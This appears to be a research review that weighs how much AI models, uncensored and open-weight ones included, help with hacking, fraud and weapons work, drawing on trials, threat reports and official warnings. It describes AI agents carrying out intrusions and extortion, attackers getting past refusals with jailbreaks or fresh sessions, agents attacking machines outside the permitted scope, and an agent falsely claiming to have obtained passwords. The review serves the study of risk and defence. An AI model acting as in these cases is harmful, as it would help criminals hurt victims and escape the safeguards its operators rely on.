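AI agents now greatly help people break into practice networks, although the chatbots of 2025 gave inexperienced users little measurable help. Real attacks involving AI rose sharply in autumn 2026, and British officials partly blame cheap open-weight models. No good trial compares people using uncensored models with people using ordinary ones, so any estimate of what an attacker gains from an uncensored model relies on indirect evidence.

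### Trials with chatbots and agents

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger of two recent randomised trials, which RAND ran at the request of the UK's AI Security Institute. The 157 participants ranged from novices to fairly technical users. Half could use leading hosted models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had no AI. The exercises included three complete attacks, each a series of linked steps.

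In the trial, AI made no clear difference to how many people completed an attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so those exercises were unlikely to show a benefit. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. The estimates were generally not statistically significant. The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, and fewer still at each skill level, so it may have missed a real effect.

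AI helped novices most on the first few questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Refusals hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. An uncensored model would have spared them these follow-ups, but the downloadable models of 2025 were less capable, so it is unclear whether they would have done better with one.

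These results were out of date within months. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same exercises to an AI agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each exercise in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a program hung. Human participants had been given eight hours, and most had failed the harder exercises even with a chatbot.

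Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. That is plausible for these exercises, but the researchers operated the software themselves and did not test whether novices could. Nobody was defending the systems, and at least one model built on progress another model had left on the target, so not every run started from scratch.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, which did give people agents. It recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code connected to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of a Claude model, while the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours, the same kind of computer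 to attack from and a separate copy of the same simulated network.

The participants with AI demonstrated 15.3 security problems on average, compared with 5.6 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 participants with AI got past the internet-facing machines and into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without. However, the highest individual score went to a participant without AI.

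Yu and colleagues also let the same AI work alone for the same length of time. It found 22 problems, more than the average person in either group, but never got into the internal network. Participants working with the AI intervened about 57 times each, most often after the first break-in, while trying to extend their access. Human direction therefore seems to have mattered most at the stage where the AI alone got stuck.

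AI also made the testers less disciplined. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI attacked machines outside the area they had permission to test, compared with two of those without it. This would be a serious fault in a professional, but it doesn't matter for criminals, who have no permission in the first place.

Yu and colleagues chose their DeepSeek model partly because it could do authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. DeepSeek normally publishes its models' weights, so this trial comes closer than RAND's to showing how much a cheap model that rarely refuses requests can help somebody with relevant experience. It still doesn't show what removing safeguards adds. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people using an open-weight model with people using an uncensored version of the same model. They would also need a group using a leading hosted model, which many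 offenders would otherwise use.

An earlier study of an open-weight model, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), does not fill this gap in the evidence. In it, 62 Meta employees spent an hour on hacking exercises with a search engine, then an hour on different exercises with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B. Because everyone used the AI second, any improvement could have come from practice. The model is also now long out of date.

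### Novices and experts

Trials differ on who benefits most. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) tested 24 experts and 24 novices on reverse engineering, which people use both to analyse malware and to find flaws to attack. AI gave the experts almost no benefit, but it doubled the rate at which novices understood the software and brought them up to the experts' level, mainly by summarising what parts of the program did.

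A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box showed the opposite pattern. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time, and elite teams up to 4.1 times as many, but less-skilled teams had weaker results with AI. The organisers did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the elite teams that used it may have been stronger to begin with.

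The disagreement probably comes partly from differences in the tasks. A summary of a piece of code helps a novice more than an expert, who can already see what the code does. An agent that can try hundreds of approaches is more useful to someone who can recognise which are promising and notice when the agent falsely reports success. This would also explain why offenders in the Cisco Talos logs who already had expertise got more from AI.

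The gap between novices and experts may close as agents need less direction. If an expert could do a break-in by hand in a day, an agent that does the whole job saves him that day, but it lets a novice carry out an attack he otherwise could not. Novices would mostly succeed against weak targets, while experts could spend the time saved on better-protected ones. Which group causes more additional harm depends on how many novices want to commit crimes and how many weak targets they can find, and none of the trials measured either.

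### Documented intrusions and malware

Anthropic described three of the best-known cases of AI misuse from 2025 in its own threat reports. Ukraine's government computer emergency response team reported the LameHug malware that July, and the security company ESET reported PromptLock in August. The 2026 cases include the attack on Telegram apps that Talos found in exposed logs and an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation, which Johnson (2026) describes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

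| Case | AI tool | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Claude Code, using a hosted model | An offender targeted at least 17 organisations for data theft and extortion, with some demands above $500,000 |
| Ransomware sales, 2025 | Claude, a hosted model | A seller offered ransomware packages for $400 to $1,200 |
| Espionage, 2025 | Claude Code, using a hosted model | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state attacked about 30 targets and got into a few |
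| LameHug, 2025 | An open-weight Qwen model on a hosted service | Malware sent to Ukrainian officials used the model to write commands for collecting files and system information |
| PromptLock, 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b | A research prototype of ransomware, with no known victims |
| Telegram apps, reported in 2026 | An uncensored model | An agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users |
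| Argentine healthcare organisation, reported in 2026 | An agent; model not named | The agent found and exploited a way in within 90 minutes |

The extortionist could have used existing hacking software or hired accomplices, but Anthropic thought the attacks would have been harder and slower for one person working by hand. This suggests that AI let him reach more victims. In mid-2025 he would have struggled to find a downloadable model that worked as well on long tasks. A year later he could have used GLM-5.2, which got as far through the UK institute's simulated network as a Claude model released after Anthropic reported this case, so closing his account would no longer keep him from using AI of that quality.

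Anthropic judged that the ransomware seller could not have written essential parts of his product without Claude, so AI made his business possible. His customers gained much less, because they could already buy ransomware from other criminals or use leaked kits, which had circulated for years.

The espionage group needed AI the least, because it relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can get, and a state can employ skilled staff to use them. AI probably helped it mainly by saving labour. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic published no technical traces that would let outsiders check its account, including its estimate of Claude's share of the work.

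LameHug is a real case of malware that used an open-weight model, but the model probably added little. The Ukrainian team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. Programmers that skilled could easily have written the commands themselves. Having a model write them during the attack may make the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise, but the malware fails if somebody blocks its connection to the model. The attackers did not run the model themselves, so the hosting service could have cut them off, even though the weights were public.

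PromptLock is a prototype built by researchers at New York University, though it is often cited as the first AI-powered ransomware. ESET initially announced it that way, before the researchers explained that it was theirs. It shows that an open-weight model can write the parts of a ransomware attack while the attack is running. It does not show that criminals have done this, or that it would work better for them than ordinary ransomware.

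Of the 2026 cases, the Telegram attack has the clearest link to an uncensored model, because the offender's own logs record his switch to it. But without that model, he might have found a jailbreak instead, and a competent person could have found several of the flaws by hand.

The Argentine case is less certain. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described it in a talk where he also said that older, easily available models such as DeepSeek's can be powerful in skilled hands. Johnson's account does not identify the model used in the attack. The attacker gave only rudimentary instructions and left the agent to work out how to get in. The agent used a well-known type of flaw that free scanning programs have long been able to detect, so a person with some training could have found it too, and AI mainly removed the need for that training.

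### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that steers an AI model through an attack. Security professionals originally built these frameworks for authorised testing.

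The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to hosted models. This statement is the strongest official evidence that open-weight models have contributed to a rise in crime, but public accounts of it don't show how many attackers used each source. If most used resold access, they would have had capable AI even without open-weight models, at least until the providers closed the accounts. Those providers could have done little to stop attackers who used open models.

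The NCSC says AI has changed the speed and volume of attacks much more than their sophistication. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the AI agents' tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. But the agents worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failed attempts and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. It thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

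More attacks can still do a lot of damage, even if they are no more sophisticated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company in 200 has left the same old flaw unpatched. An attacker who checks 20 companies by hand has about a 10% chance of finding a vulnerable one. An AI agent that checks 2,000 will find about ten. Companies that used to escape because nobody had time to check them are now at risk.

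Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target instead of reusing the same programs. This makes attackers harder to identify by their tools, even if the new malware does nothing that older malware could not.

It is also unclear how far total attacks have risen. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of software flaws being discovered. The later statement does not necessarily contradict this, because some attackers may have started to use AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. AI-assisted attacks would then rise by more than total attacks.

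In Japan, the total did rise, at least for reported breaches. *Double Trouble* (2026), Nippon.com's analysis of data from Japan's privacy regulator, gives 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true number of breaches was probably higher.

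But one attack can produce many reports, because when attackers break into a supplier of online services, every customer whose data they take may have to file one. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on one such supplier on 13 November that affected about 2,200 companies. If each company reported it, that attack alone would produce more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received from April to mid-October. A private survey counted 237 breaches in Japan in November. Of these, 52 were at such suppliers, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. So attackers seem to have hit more suppliers, but the number of attacks may have increased less than the number of reports.

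The Japanese evidence on AI is weaker still. *Double Trouble* states only that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, and the figures don't identify any model. The timing fits the British account, but attackers may also have found a profitable type of target and copied one another.

The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), connects attacks to AI more directly. It describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement agencies. (A presidential order directs American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The FBI drew on its own investigations and victims' reports. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded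 to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI did not name victims or suspects, announce arrests or give a total.

The FBI recognised some attacks from traces of a particular framework, which is good evidence that the attackers used AI. It also lists fast decisions and quick changes after failed attempts as signs of an AI agent, but these are weaker evidence because ordinary attack programs are fast too. Even a certain match doesn't show which model the attackers used, because the same framework can work with a downloaded model or with a stolen account on a hosted one.

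None of the official statements connects the rise with GLM-5.3, which appeared shortly before it. Loui described attackers using older models, whose safeguards they could easily overcome, if necessary by starting a new session and trying again. Those models were already available before September, so better frameworks, and more people who knew how to use them, may explain more of the timing than any new model does. Better models would add to the problem later, as attackers connect them to software they already have.

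### The steps AI leaves difficult

Getting into one machine is often the easiest part of an intrusion. The attacker then has to move through the network, work out which data matter and avoid detection. In a survey by Yu and colleagues of people with penetration testing experience, 40% of those who used AI named complex environments among the most common problems, and 31% named unreliable attacks. The Zero Energy results suggest that these technical problems are shrinking for the strongest closed models, but the public versions of those models have safeguards, and no open-weight model is yet as good.

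Attackers also still have trouble staying hidden. Cheap automated attacks produce so much activity that an alert defender should notice them, but none of the trials included defenders who could respond. An offender who wants to spend weeks inside a well-run company's network must still avoid mistakes that a fast, persistent agent is likely to make.

An attacker who wants money must also persuade the victim to pay and then launder the proceeds. AI already helps with the first task. The extortionist Anthropic described had Claude study stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and write the ransom notes. A model can also explain how laundering works, but laundering is harder to automate because it depends on accounts in other people's names, trustworthy accomplices to move the money and exchanges that ask few questions. Victims usually pay ransoms in cryptocurrency, and most such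 payments leave a public record that investigators can follow for years.

These remaining steps limit how much profitable crime can grow when break-ins get faster. Suppose an extortionist spends four weeks breaking into a company and six weeks negotiating the ransom and laundering it. If AI cuts the break-in to one week, the whole job takes seven weeks instead of ten, so he can commit about 43% more crimes a year, even though the break-in is four times as fast. Spies and vandals have no ransom to collect or launder, so they can turn faster break-ins into harm more directly.

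## How much does AI help fraud?

AI helps fraudsters mainly by making each message and conversation cheaper and by letting them work in languages they don't speak. In experiments, AI has also persuaded people at least as well as trained humans, but nobody has measured how much more money victims lose because of it. Fraudsters can get most of this help from ordinary hosted models, so uncensored models seem to add little to written fraud.

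### Why an ordinary chatbot is often enough

Fraudsters should need uncensored models less than malware writers do, because a model often cannot distinguish their requests from legitimate ones by the text alone. A program that locks somebody's files looks dangerous whoever asks for it, but a note about a waiting parcel or a week of friendly conversation can be fraudulent or harmless depending on who sends it and why.

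The refusal data partly support this argument. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found that most models refused explicit requests for phishing but wrote equally deceptive emails when the request looked ordinary. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent six hosted models a total of 240 requests for scam messages aimed at older people. Some requests were openly criminal, while others used jailbreaks or did not mention a criminal purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least, and each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of the four request categories. These percentages are rough because each category had only ten requests per model and another AI model judged the answers.

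The news agency Reuters worked with Heiding and ran its own tests. Its article *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that the chatbots mostly refused requests that were clearly meant to defraud, but answered identical requests inconsistently and complied when given simple pretexts.

Filters that check a model's output catch some kinds of fraud better than others. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested three companies' filters on several kinds of scam, including 250 week-long conversations that an AI wrote in the style of a romance scam. In these scams, the offender builds a relationship before steering the victim into a fake investment. Meta's filter flagged 98% of the fake tax demands and 76% of the online-shopping scams. None of the three filters correctly identified any of the romance scams, and the few alarms they raised were mistakes,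 such as treating a compliment as harassment. The argument that fraud looks harmless therefore holds best for slow scams that depend on trust, and less well for messages full of threats and payment demands.

Like the users of criminal forums, the syndicates that run scam compounds in Southeast Asia chose a mainstream AI product. These syndicates force trafficked people to defraud strangers online. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with the compounds, and all 34 of those asked about AI reported daily use of ChatGPT. Three former forced labourers told Reuters that they had routinely used it to translate, role-play and write believable answers to victims' questions. Managers, who feared surveillance by the Chinese government, told workers to avoid Chinese models.

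An uncensored or open-weight model could still help a fraudster who wants to automate thousands of conversations. Each conversation may look innocent, but the provider of a hosted model can notice that one account is running all of them. OpenAI told Reuters that its investigators watch for scams and cut off offenders, which they could not do if the fraudsters ran their own model.

### Success with each victim

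Four experiments measure how well AI deceives or persuades people. Three imitate fraud. The fourth, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested honest persuasion, including an appeal for a real charity.

| Experiment | Participants | Models and safeguards | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people recruited around universities | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; safeguards on | An expert's email; ordinary spam | 54% clicked on AI emails, 54% on the expert's, 12% on spam |
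| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | Five chatbots; safeguards on, but jailbroken | Nothing | 11% clicked at least once |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 volunteers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o; safeguards on, but they did not stop the deception | Briefly trained university staff | 46% did what the AI asked, 18% what the human asked |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2,888 people in the donation test | Claude Opus 4.6; safeguards had no reason to block the appeal | 18 professional fundraisers | AI raised donations about three times as much |

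In the 2024 experiment, the AI searched the web for information about each person and wrote them an individual email. The experts sent everyone in their group the same email offering research work. The two methods did equally well, but with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. A fourth group received AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited, and 56% of that group clicked.

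The test with older volunteers had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written scams can work, but not that they work better than others. Reuters' reporters chose nine emails, as a criminal might, from several dozen that the chatbots had produced, and sent each volunteer one to three of them. Recipients clicked on 12 of the 268 emails, or 4.5%. Reuters cites a click rate of 5.8% from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send simulated phishing emails to their own employees. Office workers and retired volunteers are too different to compare directly, but nothing here suggests that the AI emails were unusually effective. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

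Gressel and colleagues ran a study that more closely resembled a long scam. For seven days, each participant exchanged text messages with two supposed strangers, one human and one AI. On the last day, both asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

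The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, which could explain some of the gap. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it would take more money than an experienced scammer.

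The donation test has the strongest design, because it was large, assigned participants at random and involved real money. Participants chatted with Claude or a professional fundraiser, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for the same charity for seven years.

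This advantage might not carry over fully to scams in which the AI poses as a person. In other experiments in the same paper, either an AI model or an elite competitive debater tried to change participants' minds about a political issue. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A scammer posing as a lover would have to give up much of this advantage, because answering every message instantly with 300 words would arouse suspicion. He could use it more freely when posing as a company's helpdesk or an investment adviser.

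In a more worrying finding from the political research, people largely could not tell when their partner was making things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. This is more useful to a fraudster than to an honest campaigner, who has to stick to the truth.

### Volume, languages and labour

AI most clearly helps fraudsters by saving labour. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research a target and write a personal email by hand. Having AI do the same work cost roughly four cents.

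They used these figures to model a phisher's profits. The model assumes that each successful fraud brings in $136 and, in the middle scenario, that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate borrowed from legitimate marketing. For someone who could otherwise earn an average Russian wage, AI phishing made about $95 an hour, while expert phishing lost $2 an hour. People clicked on both kinds of email equally often, so almost all of the gap comes from labour, which the model sets at 30 minutes for each expert email and one minute for each AI email.

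That comparison is unfair to the experts, because they sent one email to their whole group of about 25. Half an hour's work spread over 25 people is little more than a minute each, which removes most of the gap. Heiding and colleagues expect that a single email would fail with a larger, more varied group, where AI would have a real advantage. They also estimate that building the system costs about $16,000, so in the middle scenario a phisher would need about 10,000 targets to break even. Their model leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, so it overstates profits for every method.

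A fraudster can earn more from cheap AI messages even if they are worse than human-written ones. In an invented example, he pays somebody $50 a day to write 100 careful messages. Two recipients (2%) each send him $100, which leaves him $150 after wages. For the same $50, an AI could write and send 5,000 cruder messages at a cent each. If only 0.2% of recipients send $100, he still has ten victims and makes a profit of $950, more than six times as much. However, he needs 5,000 addresses and a way past the spam filters, and somebody has to deal with ten victims instead of two.

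Chatbots also help scammers write in other languages, which gives them access to people they could hardly have approached otherwise, even if each of those people is no easier to deceive. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to write to victims in languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Translation programs existed before, but a chatbot can also match the tone of a wealthy professional and draft a reply that fits the earlier conversation.

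AI could save scam operations a lot of labour. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with victims or built up their trust, almost entirely by text. Yet the researchers found no operation that had automated the whole scam. Senior staff still persuaded victims to pay, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. Insiders said the main obstacle to automating the earlier stages was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through its provider.

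Those interviews ended in 2025, and cheap open-weight models may since have made AI more worthwhile for fraudsters. In the UK institute's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost a small fraction of what a Claude model cost on the same tasks. Prices for long conversations will differ, but the low price of freely available models could help fraudsters more than the fact that they refuse fewer requests.

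### Cloned voices and faces

Voice and video impersonation makes calls a less reliable way to confirm a written message. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints from the public, describes callers who clone the voice of a relative in distress or an executive ordering a payment. Other fraudsters make fake videos of celebrities or chief executives recommending an investment. Some use false voices in online job interviews, usually to get into an employer's computer network.

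Scam compounds now routinely use short video calls with a swapped face to reassure victims who want to see the person they have been writing to. Operators previously needed a stand-in for these calls, so AI saves them some trouble and can keep the face consistent with the photographs they have already sent. None of the four experiments tested voice or video, so it is unclear how much either raises the chance that a victim pays.

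Free availability may matter more for voice cloning than for text generation. The words "I've had an accident" are harmless in themselves, and the fraud depends on whose voice says them. A company that hosts a voice-cloning service can require proof that the speaker agreed, but nobody checks for consent when someone runs the software on their own computer.

Reported losses from these scams are small so far. Victims of distress calls reported losing just over $5 million in 2025. Businesses reported losing about $30 million to email and payment fraud involving AI, out of $3 billion for that type of fraud. The $30 million includes fraud using written messages as well as cloned voices. It comes from only 135 complaints, averaging over $220,000 each, so a few large cases could change the total greatly.

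### What the loss figures count

The FBI linked AI to $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to it in 2025, or 4.3%. People over 60 lost $352 million of the AI-linked amount. The FBI did not record AI separately in earlier years, so these losses can't be compared with previous years to show a trend.

A complaint gets the AI label because of the information in it, so the label will miss much of the fraud written with AI, which gives victims no clue that AI was used. Victims may recognise a cloned voice once the real person denies having called. The label may also include cases in which the offender used no AI, since somebody who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme would naturally mention AI in the complaint.

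Evidence from romance scams suggests that the undercount is large. The FBI linked only 2% of romance scam losses to AI, yet every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said that workers used ChatGPT daily. But scam compounds still rely mainly on human labour, so many of their victims would probably have lost money even without AI.

Total losses are rising fast, which fits the idea that AI is helping but does not prove it. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025. Reported fraud in Europe rose by almost 70% that year, according to Interpol figures in the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*. Interpol forecasts another large increase over the next three to five years, mainly because of AI and deepfakes. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and warns that AI makes fraudsters' approaches more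 personal and convincing.

Factors other than AI could also explain the growth. Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused the largest losses in the FBI's figures, at $7.2 billion, and the FBI attributes it largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If these groups ran more compounds with more workers, losses would rise even if AI had not improved.

### Crowded markets and wary victims

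If every fraudster can send thousands of convincing messages, people will receive more of them and may trust each one less. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the large profits in their model may last only until people and companies adapt. No one has yet measured such an effect, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The study of paid criminal services found that people recognised AI-written phishing more often than older phishing, but the AI-written emails came from the weak models of 2023. Knowing that AI wrote a message may not protect people either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

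FBI figures show that phishing complaints from people over 60 roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 48,064, and their reported losses almost quadrupled, to $77 million. Victims could still be growing warier if the number of scam messages is growing faster than losses. Nobody knows how many such messages criminals send, so nobody can calculate what share succeed.

Defenders can also automate their work. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 genuine emails, far too few to show how often the model would block real mail. Such a filter would also have trouble with romance scams, in which most messages contain nothing suspicious.

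Recipients' wariness is a weaker defence when fraud costs little to run. In the invented example, the fraudster loses money if he hires a writer and fewer than one recipient in 200 pays, but with AI he loses money only if fewer than one in 10,000 does. Filters and blocked accounts could hurt him more than wariness does, because they raise the cost of reaching each person.

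## How much does AI help people who seek instructions for weapons or drugs?

AI models now outscore most experts on written biology tests, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear evidence that they help beginners complete the practical work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much better. Open-weight models tend to refuse fewer dangerous biology questions than leading hosted models, but the difference in refusals doesn't show how many more people could make a weapon with them. Most of the evidence concerns biological weapons, and none of the trials described here tested help with making drugs.

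### From an answer to a result

A person can make a weapon or an illegal drug with AI's help only if the model answers, the answer is correct, and the person can carry it out. Refusal rates measure only whether the model answers. Reflection AI, which develops the open-weight model Beam, put 398 high-risk biology requests to 13 open-weight models (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It counted any reply that addressed the request as an answer, even if the reply was incomplete or wrong. CAISI's similar test of GLM-5.2 scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the detail was accurate.

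As an invented example, suppose 200 untrained people ask a model for help with a dangerous project. The model refuses 120 of them and answers 80. Half of the answers are correct, and one in 20 people with a correct answer can carry it out, so two succeed. An uncensored version answers all 200, and at the same rates five succeed. Removing the refusals more than doubles the number of successes, but 195 people still fail.

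The baseline includes textbooks, research papers and old manuals already online. If four of the 200 would have succeeded with a search engine alone, the uncensored model adds only one success. A model can still improve on public material by gathering scattered facts, explaining them to a beginner and answering follow-up questions. A test that only checks whether each fact is available online would not measure that help.

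*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning an experiment, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. It argues that lone offenders gain mainly information and advice, and that their lack of expertise and practical ability still holds them back. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment.

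### Beginners in a real laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search results, which avoided one of the problems that *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes.

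The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks, three of which together simulated the work of producing a virus. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

The AI group could use the leading hosted models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These ran without their outer filters but presumably kept their trained refusals, so the trial did not test uncensored models.

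AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. However, excluding people who dropped out can bias a comparison, because those who stay may differ between the groups.

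People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group in 21 of them. From all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

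The trial was too small to settle the question, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers expected. They had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With the low success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

The participants' conversations with the models help explain why AI did not help more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for a task involving DNA. The AI group therefore submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight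 weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, whereas an offender would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them. Completing every task would therefore not have shown that a participant could make a weapon.

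But the trial may underestimate what a determined person could do with AI. One of its authors argues in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. People may also build tools months after a model's release that make it more useful.

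The result still surprised most of the experts and experienced forecasters the researchers had asked for predictions, and several lowered their risk estimates somewhat. But companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. The post suggests running such trials about twice a year, but acknowledges that this would be too slow for models that can't be recalled once released.

An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), found that one more participant finished with AI than without. The pilot had only ten participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

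### Plans on paper

Testing whether AI helps people write a plan is much easier, because it doesn't require a laboratory. The early RAND and OpenAI studies tested this, and neither found a significant benefit from AI. RAND had 15 small teams plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from summer 2023. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave some of the participants access to a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards.

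Those studies mainly examined whether a model could tell people anything useful that they would not find with a search engine. But according to METR, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on problem-solving questions in their own specialities. The question now is how much of that knowledge other people can use.

AI can give beginners a good deal of help with tasks done on a computer. In one trial of biology tasks that needed no laboratory, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the beginners did with them, so the beginners were not getting all the help available.

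Planning an attack is harder than answering questions, and the results are less consistent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased AI model and others with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

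A difference had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale to count as a real improvement. It also had to appear both when people used AI to write a new plan and when they used it to revise an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

The experts also rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 69% of chemical cases and 19% of biological ones, but neither set of plans showed a confirmed improvement. Good explanations evidently did not always lead to better plans. The standard for confirming an improvement was strict, so the study does not rule out smaller gains. Also, nobody carried out any of the plans.

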